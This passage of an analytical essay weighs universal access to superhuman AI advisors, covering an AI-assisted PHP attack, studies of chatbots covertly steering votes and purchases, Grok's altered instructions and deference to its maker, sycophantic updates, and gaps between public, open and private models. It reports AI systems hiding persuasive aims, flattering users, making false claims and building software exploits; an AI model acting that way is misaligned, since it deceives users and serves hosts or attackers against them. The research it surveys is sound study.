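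Dream found that the attacker had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had used the Chinese AI models DeepSeek and Kimi. The attacker seems to have combined tools from several developers, so a refusal by one of them might have done little to stop the attack. It is unclear how much the AI contributed, since the attacker was clearly skilled and might have managed without it.

### Why most websites escaped

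*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. OpenAI sells that AI, but the dates largely support its claim. Defenders knew about the flaws in August, more than two months before the first known attack attempts. Even so, attacks began before the public announcement. Whittaker suggests that these attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. He thinks the secrecy largely worked, and that it was also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

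Both advantages could disappear if everyone had a superhuman advisor. The secrecy gave selected defenders a ten-week head start, which is the opposite of equal access. Since four organisations found the same flaws, an attacker with similar tools could presumably have found them too. If anyone could ask a public advisor to find such flaws, defenders might have only days before someone used them.

The attack's difficulty kept out amateurs more than experts. SC Media UK reports that Trail of Bits says it has an unreleased attack that works against ordinary servers. A superhuman advisor might give an amateur the same ability.

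The advisor would also help defenders work faster, but only on part of the job. It could write several possible repairs and test which of them broke other software. In 2024, though, PHP's developers had known about one flaw without agreeing on what to do, and they were short of people with the right expertise. Whittaker notes that the foundation now receives more reports of flaws while its number of contributors stays about the same. A public advisor that found flaws for everyone could worsen this backlog unless it also did much of the repair work.

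### How fast people install repairs

Once a repair exists, someone has to install it. An analysis of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP found that at least 758,000 used versions the developers no longer update. Greig reported on the day the repair came out that security researchers at the networking company Cisco estimated about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive it.

Owners neglected their websites long before this emergency. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* found that over 70% of the publicly visible sites running WordPress, a popular program for building websites, used outdated versions of PHP, although updates were free. A florist who last thought about her website four years ago won't ask an advisor whether it needs an update. An AI agent with permission to install updates, or a hosting company that updated every customer's site, would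 help her more than even the best advice.

A repair may not end the danger either. In November, researchers disclosed another flaw that reopened the same route into PHP (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). Defenders then had to start again on many of the same neglected servers.

Attackers can move much faster once they have a working method. In spring 2026 they quietly probed a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, for 17 days. After someone published a working attack, they exploited the flaw heavily for 72 hours, according to rfxn's *cPanel SessionScribe field notes*. The number of machines newly classified as malicious roughly doubled overnight, according to Censys' *The cPanel Situation Is…*. Neither account attributes the surge to AI. The cPanel case suggests that PHP's users fared better mainly because no reliable attack was public,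 and an AI advisor that could write one on request would remove that protection.

Figures for software as a whole are more reassuring. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days in the first half of 2026, according to a report quoted on Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* page. That number held steady while the number of flaws disclosed rose. But it doesn't measure how many victims there were, because a flaw in PHP counts the same as one in a program that hardly anyone uses.

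The record on software partly supports the idea that defenders can benefit from AI at least as much as attackers. AI helped defenders find two dangerous flaws in time to protect many of the most important systems. The record is much weaker support for the idea that equal access would produce the same result, because the defenders had a head start and the attackers didn't have a superhuman advisor. Organisations with good security staff would probably do well with such an advisor, but those with old equipment and nobody to maintain it could do badly for years.

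### Why few disasters so far is weak evidence

Hundreds of millions of people have used AI for several years without causing a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a few years can easily pass without a rare event. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 20% a year, there would be a 51% chance of going three years without one.

Those years also didn't test universal access to superhuman advice. For most of that time, the available models were much weaker, and the leading developers tried to stop users from getting help with weapons. An attacker who needs two years to prepare and started with a model released last year would not have attacked yet.

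Observers may also learn about attacks late or never. On 26 October, someone relying on public reports would have concluded that PHP2Shell had harmed no real organisation, although Dream's evidence places the break-ins two or three days earlier. Reports can also overstate harm, and companies had to retract claims of successful attacks that same week. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted.

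Near misses can provide better evidence than disasters because there are more of them. Investigators could record how far each attacker got, which AI tools they used and what stopped them. If attackers failed more often for lack of materials than for lack of knowledge, better advice would add little danger. The PHP attacks suggest that better advice would be more dangerous in software, because many people had access to vulnerable servers but few knew how to break into them.

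## Experiments and incidents showing what the host can do to users

Ben Goertzel objected that Meta would give people access to its AI but no power over it, and called the plan "the same old walled garden with a much bigger brain", according to Shimabukuro. He also pointed out that "everyone" has exceptions, since Zuckerberg supports export controls and would give American defence and intelligence agencies privileged access. Goertzel has his own stake in the matter, as he heads SingularityNET and promotes a decentralised alternative that would run partly on community-owned computing, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Path to Robust deAGI*.

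His objection holds for any advisor that has a host. The host can shape answers in general, favour a particular product or candidate, read what users type, change the model without telling anyone, or stop serving someone. Newspapers and search engines have long had some of these powers. But a newspaper's readers all see the same page, so a critic can object to it, whereas an advisor answers each person privately, often just as they are deciding what to do.

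### How far a conversation can move opinions

Two studies published in December 2025, one in Nature and one in Science, measured how much a chatbot can change political opinions when researchers tell it to. For the Nature study, Hause Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Each exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved people 2 to 3 points towards the AI's candidate on a scale from 0 to 100, and that about a third of the shift remained a month later. It puts the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone can warm to a candidate by 3 points and still vote for the other one.

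Scientific American reports that the results were more striking among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. In Massachusetts, the shift in views on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs reached double digits. People probably had weaker views about psychedelics than about Trump. A host would likewise have the most influence on questions its users hadn't thought much about, which are the ones people bring to an advisor.

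The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Outside an experiment, voters can ignore open persuasion or check it against the other side's arguments.

The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was far larger. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the versions of the AI moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points out of 100. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and 36% to 42% of its effect remained a month later.

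Much of this persuasive power came from developers' choices that users can't see. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

The researchers also did their own post-training, using 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and the software sent the one this second model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. The host of a popular advisor could use the same method with far more conversations, but would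 have to guess from them whether users had changed their minds.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI using every technique combined shifted opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of that AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to be a by-product, since the AI persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and telling one model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. A superhuman advisor might know enough true facts to be just as persuasive without making any errors a fact-checker could catch.

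The study paid its participants, and few voters may want to spend nine minutes debating housing policy with a chatbot. Suppose 60 million of a country's 100 million voters use the same advisor, a tenth of them ask it about the election, and it switches 5% of those from one candidate to the other. That is 300,000 votes, which would move the gap between the two candidates by 0.6 percentage points. A host could decide only a close election this way.

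### Steering that users don't notice

People who ask an advisor for help with a choice usually don't expect it to take a side. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what a host could do with that trust. In the experiment, 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book with help from either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

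The last column of the table shows how well people spotted the promotion. It gives the share of each person's suspected books that were actually sponsored, averaged across people, with anyone who suspected none counted as zero.

| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine put them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
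| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A host trying to avoid detection would lose some influence but would still sell sponsored books to nearly twice as many people as the search engine did. Labels barely helped. The five models performed about equally, so switching to another company's model would not have protected users if the new host gave it the same instructions.

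People were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search engine. This undermines Zuckerberg's argument that people won't adopt agents that act against their interests, because the customers in this shop didn't know when the chatbots were doing so. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and again offered a dollar instead of the book, only about 5% of people in the persuasion groups changed their minds and took the money. Perhaps the rest liked the books they got. A superhuman advisor could likewise steer people towards a sponsored option almost as good as the best one, and each person would lose too little to complain.

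A chatbot's hidden political bias can also sway users' decisions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Americans a chatbot with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither, and didn't tell them which. Each participant played a mayor who divided money among four public services, discussed the split with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

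People who noticed the bias were influenced as much as those who didn't, while those who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. Fisher and colleagues couldn't control who noticed the bias, so the first result is weak evidence that noticing doesn't help. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots that appealed to particular values changed moderates' opinions, but liberals often rejected a push for higher spending that appealed to national strength.

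Some newer experiments tested whether chatbots can change people's actions and moral judgements as well as their opinions. The chatbots in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) had instructions to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing that aim. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. Their judgements changed, and the change was larger two weeks later. Effects that large from a few short chats need to be confirmed in a bigger trial, especially since the political effects shrank over time.

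An advisor that people consult all the time could renew an effect before it faded. If each monthly conversation adds 3 points and a third of the accumulated shift survives until the next, the shift levels off at 4.5 points. Daily use might have a much larger effect, or people might stop listening. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

### What hosts have already done

The clearest public cases of a host changing an advisor's answers involve Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised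 change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish them from then on.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had been active for 16 hours. Users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked for its maker's. If that is right, an advisor can favour its host even when nobody has told it to.

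These cases show that one employee could change what a widely used advisor said about politics. They don't show how often hosts make such changes, because people noticed the changes to Grok only when its answers were bizarre or included its instructions. A host that made its advisor 2% more favourable to a merger would probably leave no such clue.

Advertising gives hosts a regular reason to influence answers. Altman once called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort, but OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them affect what ChatGPT recommends. The e-book experiment suggests that separate adverts do little harm and that persuasion within the answers could do much more. Users depend on a promise they can't easily check. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto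 Runs Into Reality* argues that people shouldn't trust an assistant that advertisers can pay to steer them, and that charging people to avoid the adverts is hardly better.

Hosts also keep records of what people ask. Axios reports that Meta can use nearly every conversation with its current assistant for training, though it recently added an incognito mode. Since December 2025, Meta has also used these conversations to choose which adverts people see.

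Courts can demand the records too. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright lawsuit. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, but not those of large organisations on the Enterprise plan. It ended that September, and the court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. In February 2026 another federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude about his case. Someone who gets excellent legal advice from a superintelligent AI could therefore also be creating a record for the other side to use.

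A host can also withdraw a model that people rely on. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT overnight, then restored it for paying customers after complaints. Sometimes the host has no choice, as when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

Even the Pentagon worries about depending on a host. Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

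The argument concerned what Anthropic could do, so the ruling isn't evidence that it tampered with anything. A California court had also found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Still, an ordinary user has the same problem as the Pentagon and much less bargaining power. The case also shows a benefit of host control, since a company that can restrict its models can refuse to help a government watch its citizens.

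### When everyone has the same advisor

A host can also affect all its users at once without meaning to. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively and praise some plainly bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users at the time, far more people than a human advisor with the same fault could have reached.

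People who share an advisor are also less able to catch one another's mistakes. Suppose the lawyers on both sides of a case and the judge each have a 10% chance of missing a flaw in a contract. If they think independently, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. If they all rely on one advisor that misses it 10% of the time, all three could miss it 10% of the time. A superhuman advisor would make fewer mistakes, but fewer people would be able to notice the ones it did make.

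Bias can spread even to people who don't use the advisor. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulated a social network in which 60% of users let an AI alter what they wrote. The average opinion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias. It moved most when the AI favoured the smaller side of a nearly even split, which is also where a small shift matters most. The simulation can't show how large the effect would be in a real country.

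A host can shift users' views even if it aims for neutrality. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on some little-known issues. Participants may have changed their views because they learned the facts, or because of how the chatbot selected them. If everyone asked the same advisor, there would be no group without it to compare them with.

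### Ways to restrain the host

**Competing hosts** would let people get a second opinion, and a company would lose customers after a scandal. But few people would check every answer, and those who did might not realise they were being steered. If two advisors recommended different sponsored books, for example, it would look like a difference in taste.

Competition can also reward flattery. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), which argues for offering people a range of chatbot personalities, cites research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more often than other people did, and users trusted and preferred those chatbots. Rival models may also share errors. In the election experiments, chatbots made more false claims for right-leaning candidates in all three countries and with different models. If companies train their models on one another's answers, as Zuckerberg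 wants the law to allow, their models may share more errors.

**Open weights** prevent a company from changing a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded or reading what they ask it. Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, according to Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI*, so a compressed copy takes up about 15 gigabytes. But people who want the best advice may still need a host. A downloaded model also keeps any bias it acquired in training, and reading its weights doesn't reveal that bias. Someone else could also add a bias and pass the model on, since Hackenburg and colleagues needed only a small open model to match GPT-4o's persuasiveness.

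**Private modes** address the risk that the host will read users' conversations. Zuckerberg compares his planned mode to WhatsApp's encryption. But unlike WhatsApp, which only has to deliver messages, an AI advisor has to process them, so the model must run on the user's own device or in sealed hardware that outsiders have verified the host can't open. Either would protect a dissident or a defendant much better than a company's promise of privacy.

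A private mode would do much less to prevent manipulation. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the AI personal information about its users added only about 0.4 points to its effect. Private conversations would also make it harder to discover what the advisor had been telling people, unless users shared their records.

Outside auditors could detect some biased advice by posing as many different users, asking the same questions and comparing the answers. If an advisor normally recommends a product 20% of the time and a biased version does so 40% of the time, about 80 conversations with each version would usually reveal the difference. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21% would take about 26,000 conversations with each. Software could run that many tests cheaply, but the auditor would have to know which product to check and have an unbiased version for comparison.

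A host could also limit its steering to one town or to the week before an election. The July change to Grok lasted only 16 hours and came after xAI had promised to publish Grok's instructions. Auditors would do better with continuous access to the host's internal records, including records of what it had trained the model to do. Salvi and colleagues warn that these systems are hard to audit without such access. Tests like *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compared models from four companies, can measure how persuasive a model is on request but not whether its host is using that ability.

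**A legal duty of loyalty** would require the host to put its users' interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has long proposed a similar duty for online companies that hold people's data. Such a duty could forbid paid steering outright, which seems better than requiring labels that barely changed what readers chose. It could also let users sue without proving that a particular answer was false. But the scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose profits may depend on using the same data against users' interests.

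The duty would also be hard to enforce, because people can't sue over steering they haven't noticed. It would need audits and a rule for cases where loyalty to a user would mean helping to harm someone else. It would protect people least from the state. If a government ran the advisor, or secretly ordered a company to change it, users would have to rely on that government's own courts to enforce the duty.

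## Measurements of the gap between public and private AI

Even a host that served its users faithfully could keep its best model for itself. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, OpenAI presented a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the geometry of spheres. The proof-checking program Lean accepted the proof, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). Faisal reports in *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) that OpenAI hasn't released the model that did the work. Other mathematicians therefore couldn't put their own questions to it, though they could read its answer.

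### Models that only their developers can use

OpenAI had published an earlier batch of results on 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and credited them to an "internal frontier model". If the same model produced both sets, OpenAI had kept it private for at least 59 days. The later results may have come from a newer model, in which case the dates are weaker evidence of how long OpenAI kept a model private.

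Two older cases have clearer dates. According to *How useful is the information you get*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the long first stage of training, about seven months before releasing the model, and kept the reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. The GPT-4 figure somewhat overstates the private advantage, because a model still needs a lot of work after pretraining before it is much use. Redwood thinks competition now makes companies release models soon after they finish training and testing them. That seems right for models a company wants to sell, but a company can still hold one back, as happened with the mathematics model.

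So delays have probably shortened since 2024, at least for commercial models. Even a short delay lets the developer use a model privately for a while. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) notes that Anthropic appears to have used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them, and that OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5.

How a company uses a private model matters as much as how long the company keeps it private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves the term "internally deployed" for models that do privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or writing training data, and calls the rest "unreleased". A company that uses a private model for two months to improve its successor could lengthen its lead, while a company gains very little from a model that is only being tested during that time.

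*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&amp;D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on whether labs would release models able to do AI research. Half expected labs to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought labs would keep their largest model and sell cheaper ones trained on its answers. The public would then never get the original, so there would be no release date from which to calculate a delay.

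All of these figures depend on what companies choose to reveal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how little outsiders can see of companies' internal systems, and suggests that they run some of these with fewer safety constraints. OpenAI gained prestige by announcing its mathematics results, but a company that used a private model to plan its lobbying or trade shares would have strong reasons to keep that secret. The known cases are therefore probably the ones that matter least for concentrated power.

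### How far open weights lag behind

Researchers can measure the gap between open-weight and closed models much more reliably, because they can test both. Users can reach closed models only through a host. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Open models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index.

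Epoch AI used a generous test for whether an open model had caught up with a closed one. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those samples. An open model that was probably still worse could therefore pass. When Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

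The lag has not shrunk steadily. Epoch AI earlier estimated an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and found no clear trend among major releases. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 95 days behind. Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the company released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases by a day each day until a better open model comes out.

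A steady average gap can also hide large changes in particular skills. *Prediction*, an analysis by the AI vendor Doubleword, examined 18 benchmarks and found that open models' average lag stayed at just under five months. Their lag on coding fell from 15 months to one or two, but it grew somewhat on most other tests.

Developers' own figures understate the gap. DeepSeek's results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the leading American models in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it eight months behind. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test that asked models to rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which reduces the risk that an American agency would favor American models. Epoch AI estimates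 a four-month gap, but this may be too low, because developers can tune a model to well-known public benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that makers of open models seem to do this more.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared models' hacking ability. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched closed models released four months earlier when the tasks were short, and those released seven months earlier in long simulated attacks. The gap had been six to ten months during most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different set of tests.

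| Measured by | Period | What the tests covered | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
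| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

None of these estimates includes labs' unreleased models, so the gap between the public and the best-equipped lab is larger. They also apply only to people who can run the open model. The largest open models need a data centre, which usually means renting from a host. People who want an advisor on their own machine have to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year.

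### How much a few months are worth

Zuckerberg, speaking from inside the industry, called a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" while arguing that the government shouldn't slow American releases. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), offers some support, saying that labs recover a significant part of their training costs in the few months before competitors catch up. But this concerns a lead's value to the company selling the model. A customer who uses the model against somebody else may gain much more from the lead, or nothing.

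The best independent evidence of a large gain comes from tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026. By Raschka's measure, it was about three months behind overall. It beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). But it was far behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the target, while the most capable models managed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A model that is about three months behind overall can therefore still fail completely at a task that the best models do about half the time.

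A lead of a few months can also give defenders time. Partners with early access to Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). About five months after Mythos was announced, the researchers judged that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restricted release was worthwhile. Finding a flaw is also only the first step in fixing it. Still, the partners had months to work on flaws that attackers would soon find easier to exploit.

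For many other purposes the older model is good enough. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the testing group METR, which measures AI by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones, but either kind was good enough for tasks of under eight hours, so someone disputing a hospital bill would lose nothing by using an open model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

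A model that lags behind the best can also be good enough for an attacker. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from fixes that the developers had published but users hadn't yet received. The best closed model might have built them faster or more cheaply, but victims would be harmed either way.

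The earlier contest model gives a rough estimate of how much such a lead helps against a rival, assuming that strength is proportional to the length of task an AI can handle. A party whose AI handled tasks 1.74 times as long would beat an otherwise equal opponent about 64% of the time. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a two-month lead would give a 56% chance of winning. That is a modest advantage in a single lawsuit, but a firm that bids for a thousand contracts a year would win about 560 instead of 500. Nobody has shown that strength grows with task length, and the difference in the hacking test was far larger than this.

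Mozilla, which builds open-source AI, also estimates that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems optimistic, because an open model that learns from a closed model's answers can improve quickly while it is behind but has less to copy as it gets closer.

### What paying users get

Companies can charge for a better model or for more inference compute on the same one. Sharp and colleagues call this a pay-for-performance pattern, in which premium plans provide stronger reasoning or faster answers. They expect most people to have basic systems while inequality persists in the most valuable uses.

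On general benchmarks, using more computing power for each answer makes little difference. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power, 159.4. GPT-5.4 and its Pro version score 156.1 and 157.7. Each score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so the true benefit could be close to zero or several times the measured one.

Getting a smaller model makes much more difference. GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap version of GPT-5.4, scores 148.7, 7.4 points below the full model. That difference is nearly as large as the average gap between closed and open models. The mini version also scores slightly below GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months earlier. If a free plan offers only a small model, its users could be further behind paying customers than open models are behind closed ones.

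The size of the difference depends on the task. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released about five weeks apart:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 96% | 87% |
| Competition mathematics | 100% | 90% |
| Repairing faults in software | 81% | 73% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 41% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

By CAISI's combined score, GPT-5.5 had about 17 times the small model's odds of solving a given task. If the small model had a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 94% of the time, though a student using the small model for homework would rarely notice the difference. Part of the gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a newer generation.

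Users can also pay for more attempts. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten tries, while the two best models did so in six and seven. If each try has a one-in-ten chance and the tries are independent, ten tries give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single try with the best models. According to AISI, one such run could cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Repetition is therefore cheap for a company, and with some models for anybody. It helps only where failure does little harm and success is easy to recognise. A software team can run a hundred versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a tenant who gets only one hearing can't use repetition in this way.

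These comparisons leave out usage limits, because testers let every model finish its work. A free user whose allowance runs out halfway through reviewing a long contract may get no useful answer until the next day, however good the model is. A better test would be to attempt a week of realistic tasks on both an ordinary free account and an ordinary paid one.

Cheap models are improving, but their users aren't necessarily catching up. GPT-5.4 mini scored about 3 points higher than GPT-5 mini had seven months earlier. Over the same period, the measured gap between the mini and full versions grew from 4.4 to 7.4 points, though the scores are too uncertain to establish that it really widened.

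### What Meta's auction would do

Zuckerberg's planned auction of extra computing would replace some fixed prices with bidding. He says it would guarantee everyone the lowest possible price, but he hasn't published the rules.

Suppose Meta has ten hours of computing to sell. Ten households would each pay up to $5 for an hour, and a company would pay up to $20 an hour for eight. The company gets its eight hours and two households get one each. If everyone pays the highest losing bid, the price is $5 an hour. This is the best use of the computing as measured by what the buyers were willing to pay, because it is worth $170, compared with $50 if each household got an hour.

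Willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need. One of the eight households that got nothing might have wanted the hour to fight an eviction but had only $5 to spare. The company might have been its landlord. A low bid can result from either little need or little money, and an auction helps the richer side most when both sides of a dispute want the same computing.

An auction could still treat poorer users better than some alternatives. A tenant with one hearing could buy a lot of computing for one evening instead of paying for an expensive plan all year. Prices would probably fall when demand was low, so people who could wait would pay less. Large customers would find it harder to negotiate private discounts if everyone had to bid in the same market.

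Meta could give everyone an equal allowance and let them sell it. In the example, each household would start with an hour, and the company might buy eight of those hours for $10 each. The households would be better off than under the auction, because the money would go to them instead of Meta. But the company would still have eight hours of computing, and eight households would have none. To keep the advice equal, Meta would have to ban these sales, and some of the computing would then go to people who would rather have the money.

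How Meta allocates computing to free users may matter more than the auction's rules. If Meta set aside enough for them before auctioning the rest, nobody could outbid them for a decent basic service. But their advice might get slower or worse whenever demand from paying users rose if they got only what was left over. Zuckerberg promises free access for billions of people but doesn't say which approach he has in mind.

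### Differences between countries and groups

If Meta ran one auction for the whole world, a student in Nairobi would be bidding against firms in California. The location of the computing also matters. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The US has about 4% of the world's population, so it has received roughly 75 times as much per person as the countries outside the US and China.

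This is a better measure of control than of use, because a student in Nairobi can get an answer from a computer in Virginia. But the American government, not the Kenyan one, can tax, regulate or cut off that computer. The shares could also change quickly, because the computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, about 60% of the world's capacity is always less than a year old. A few years of building elsewhere would change the shares, although countries that start with little capacity would need far more than their present share of new chips.

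In places where a company doesn't offer its model, the best open model is in effect the best AI the public can use. In December 2026, people in those places were about three months behind the closed frontier if they could rent or buy the hardware and were willing to use a Chinese model. Raschka found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, while the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A ministry that refused Chinese software on security grounds would therefore be about three months further behind.

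The number of people using AI is a poor measure of how equal their access is. Sharp and colleagues cite research showing that ChatGPT spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries, partly because people could use it in ordinary language, an advantage over older technologies that required training. But someone who asks for a recipe once a month and a firm that runs a thousand agents all day each count as one user. Data on computing use by income level would be far more informative, and companies could publish it without identifying anyone.

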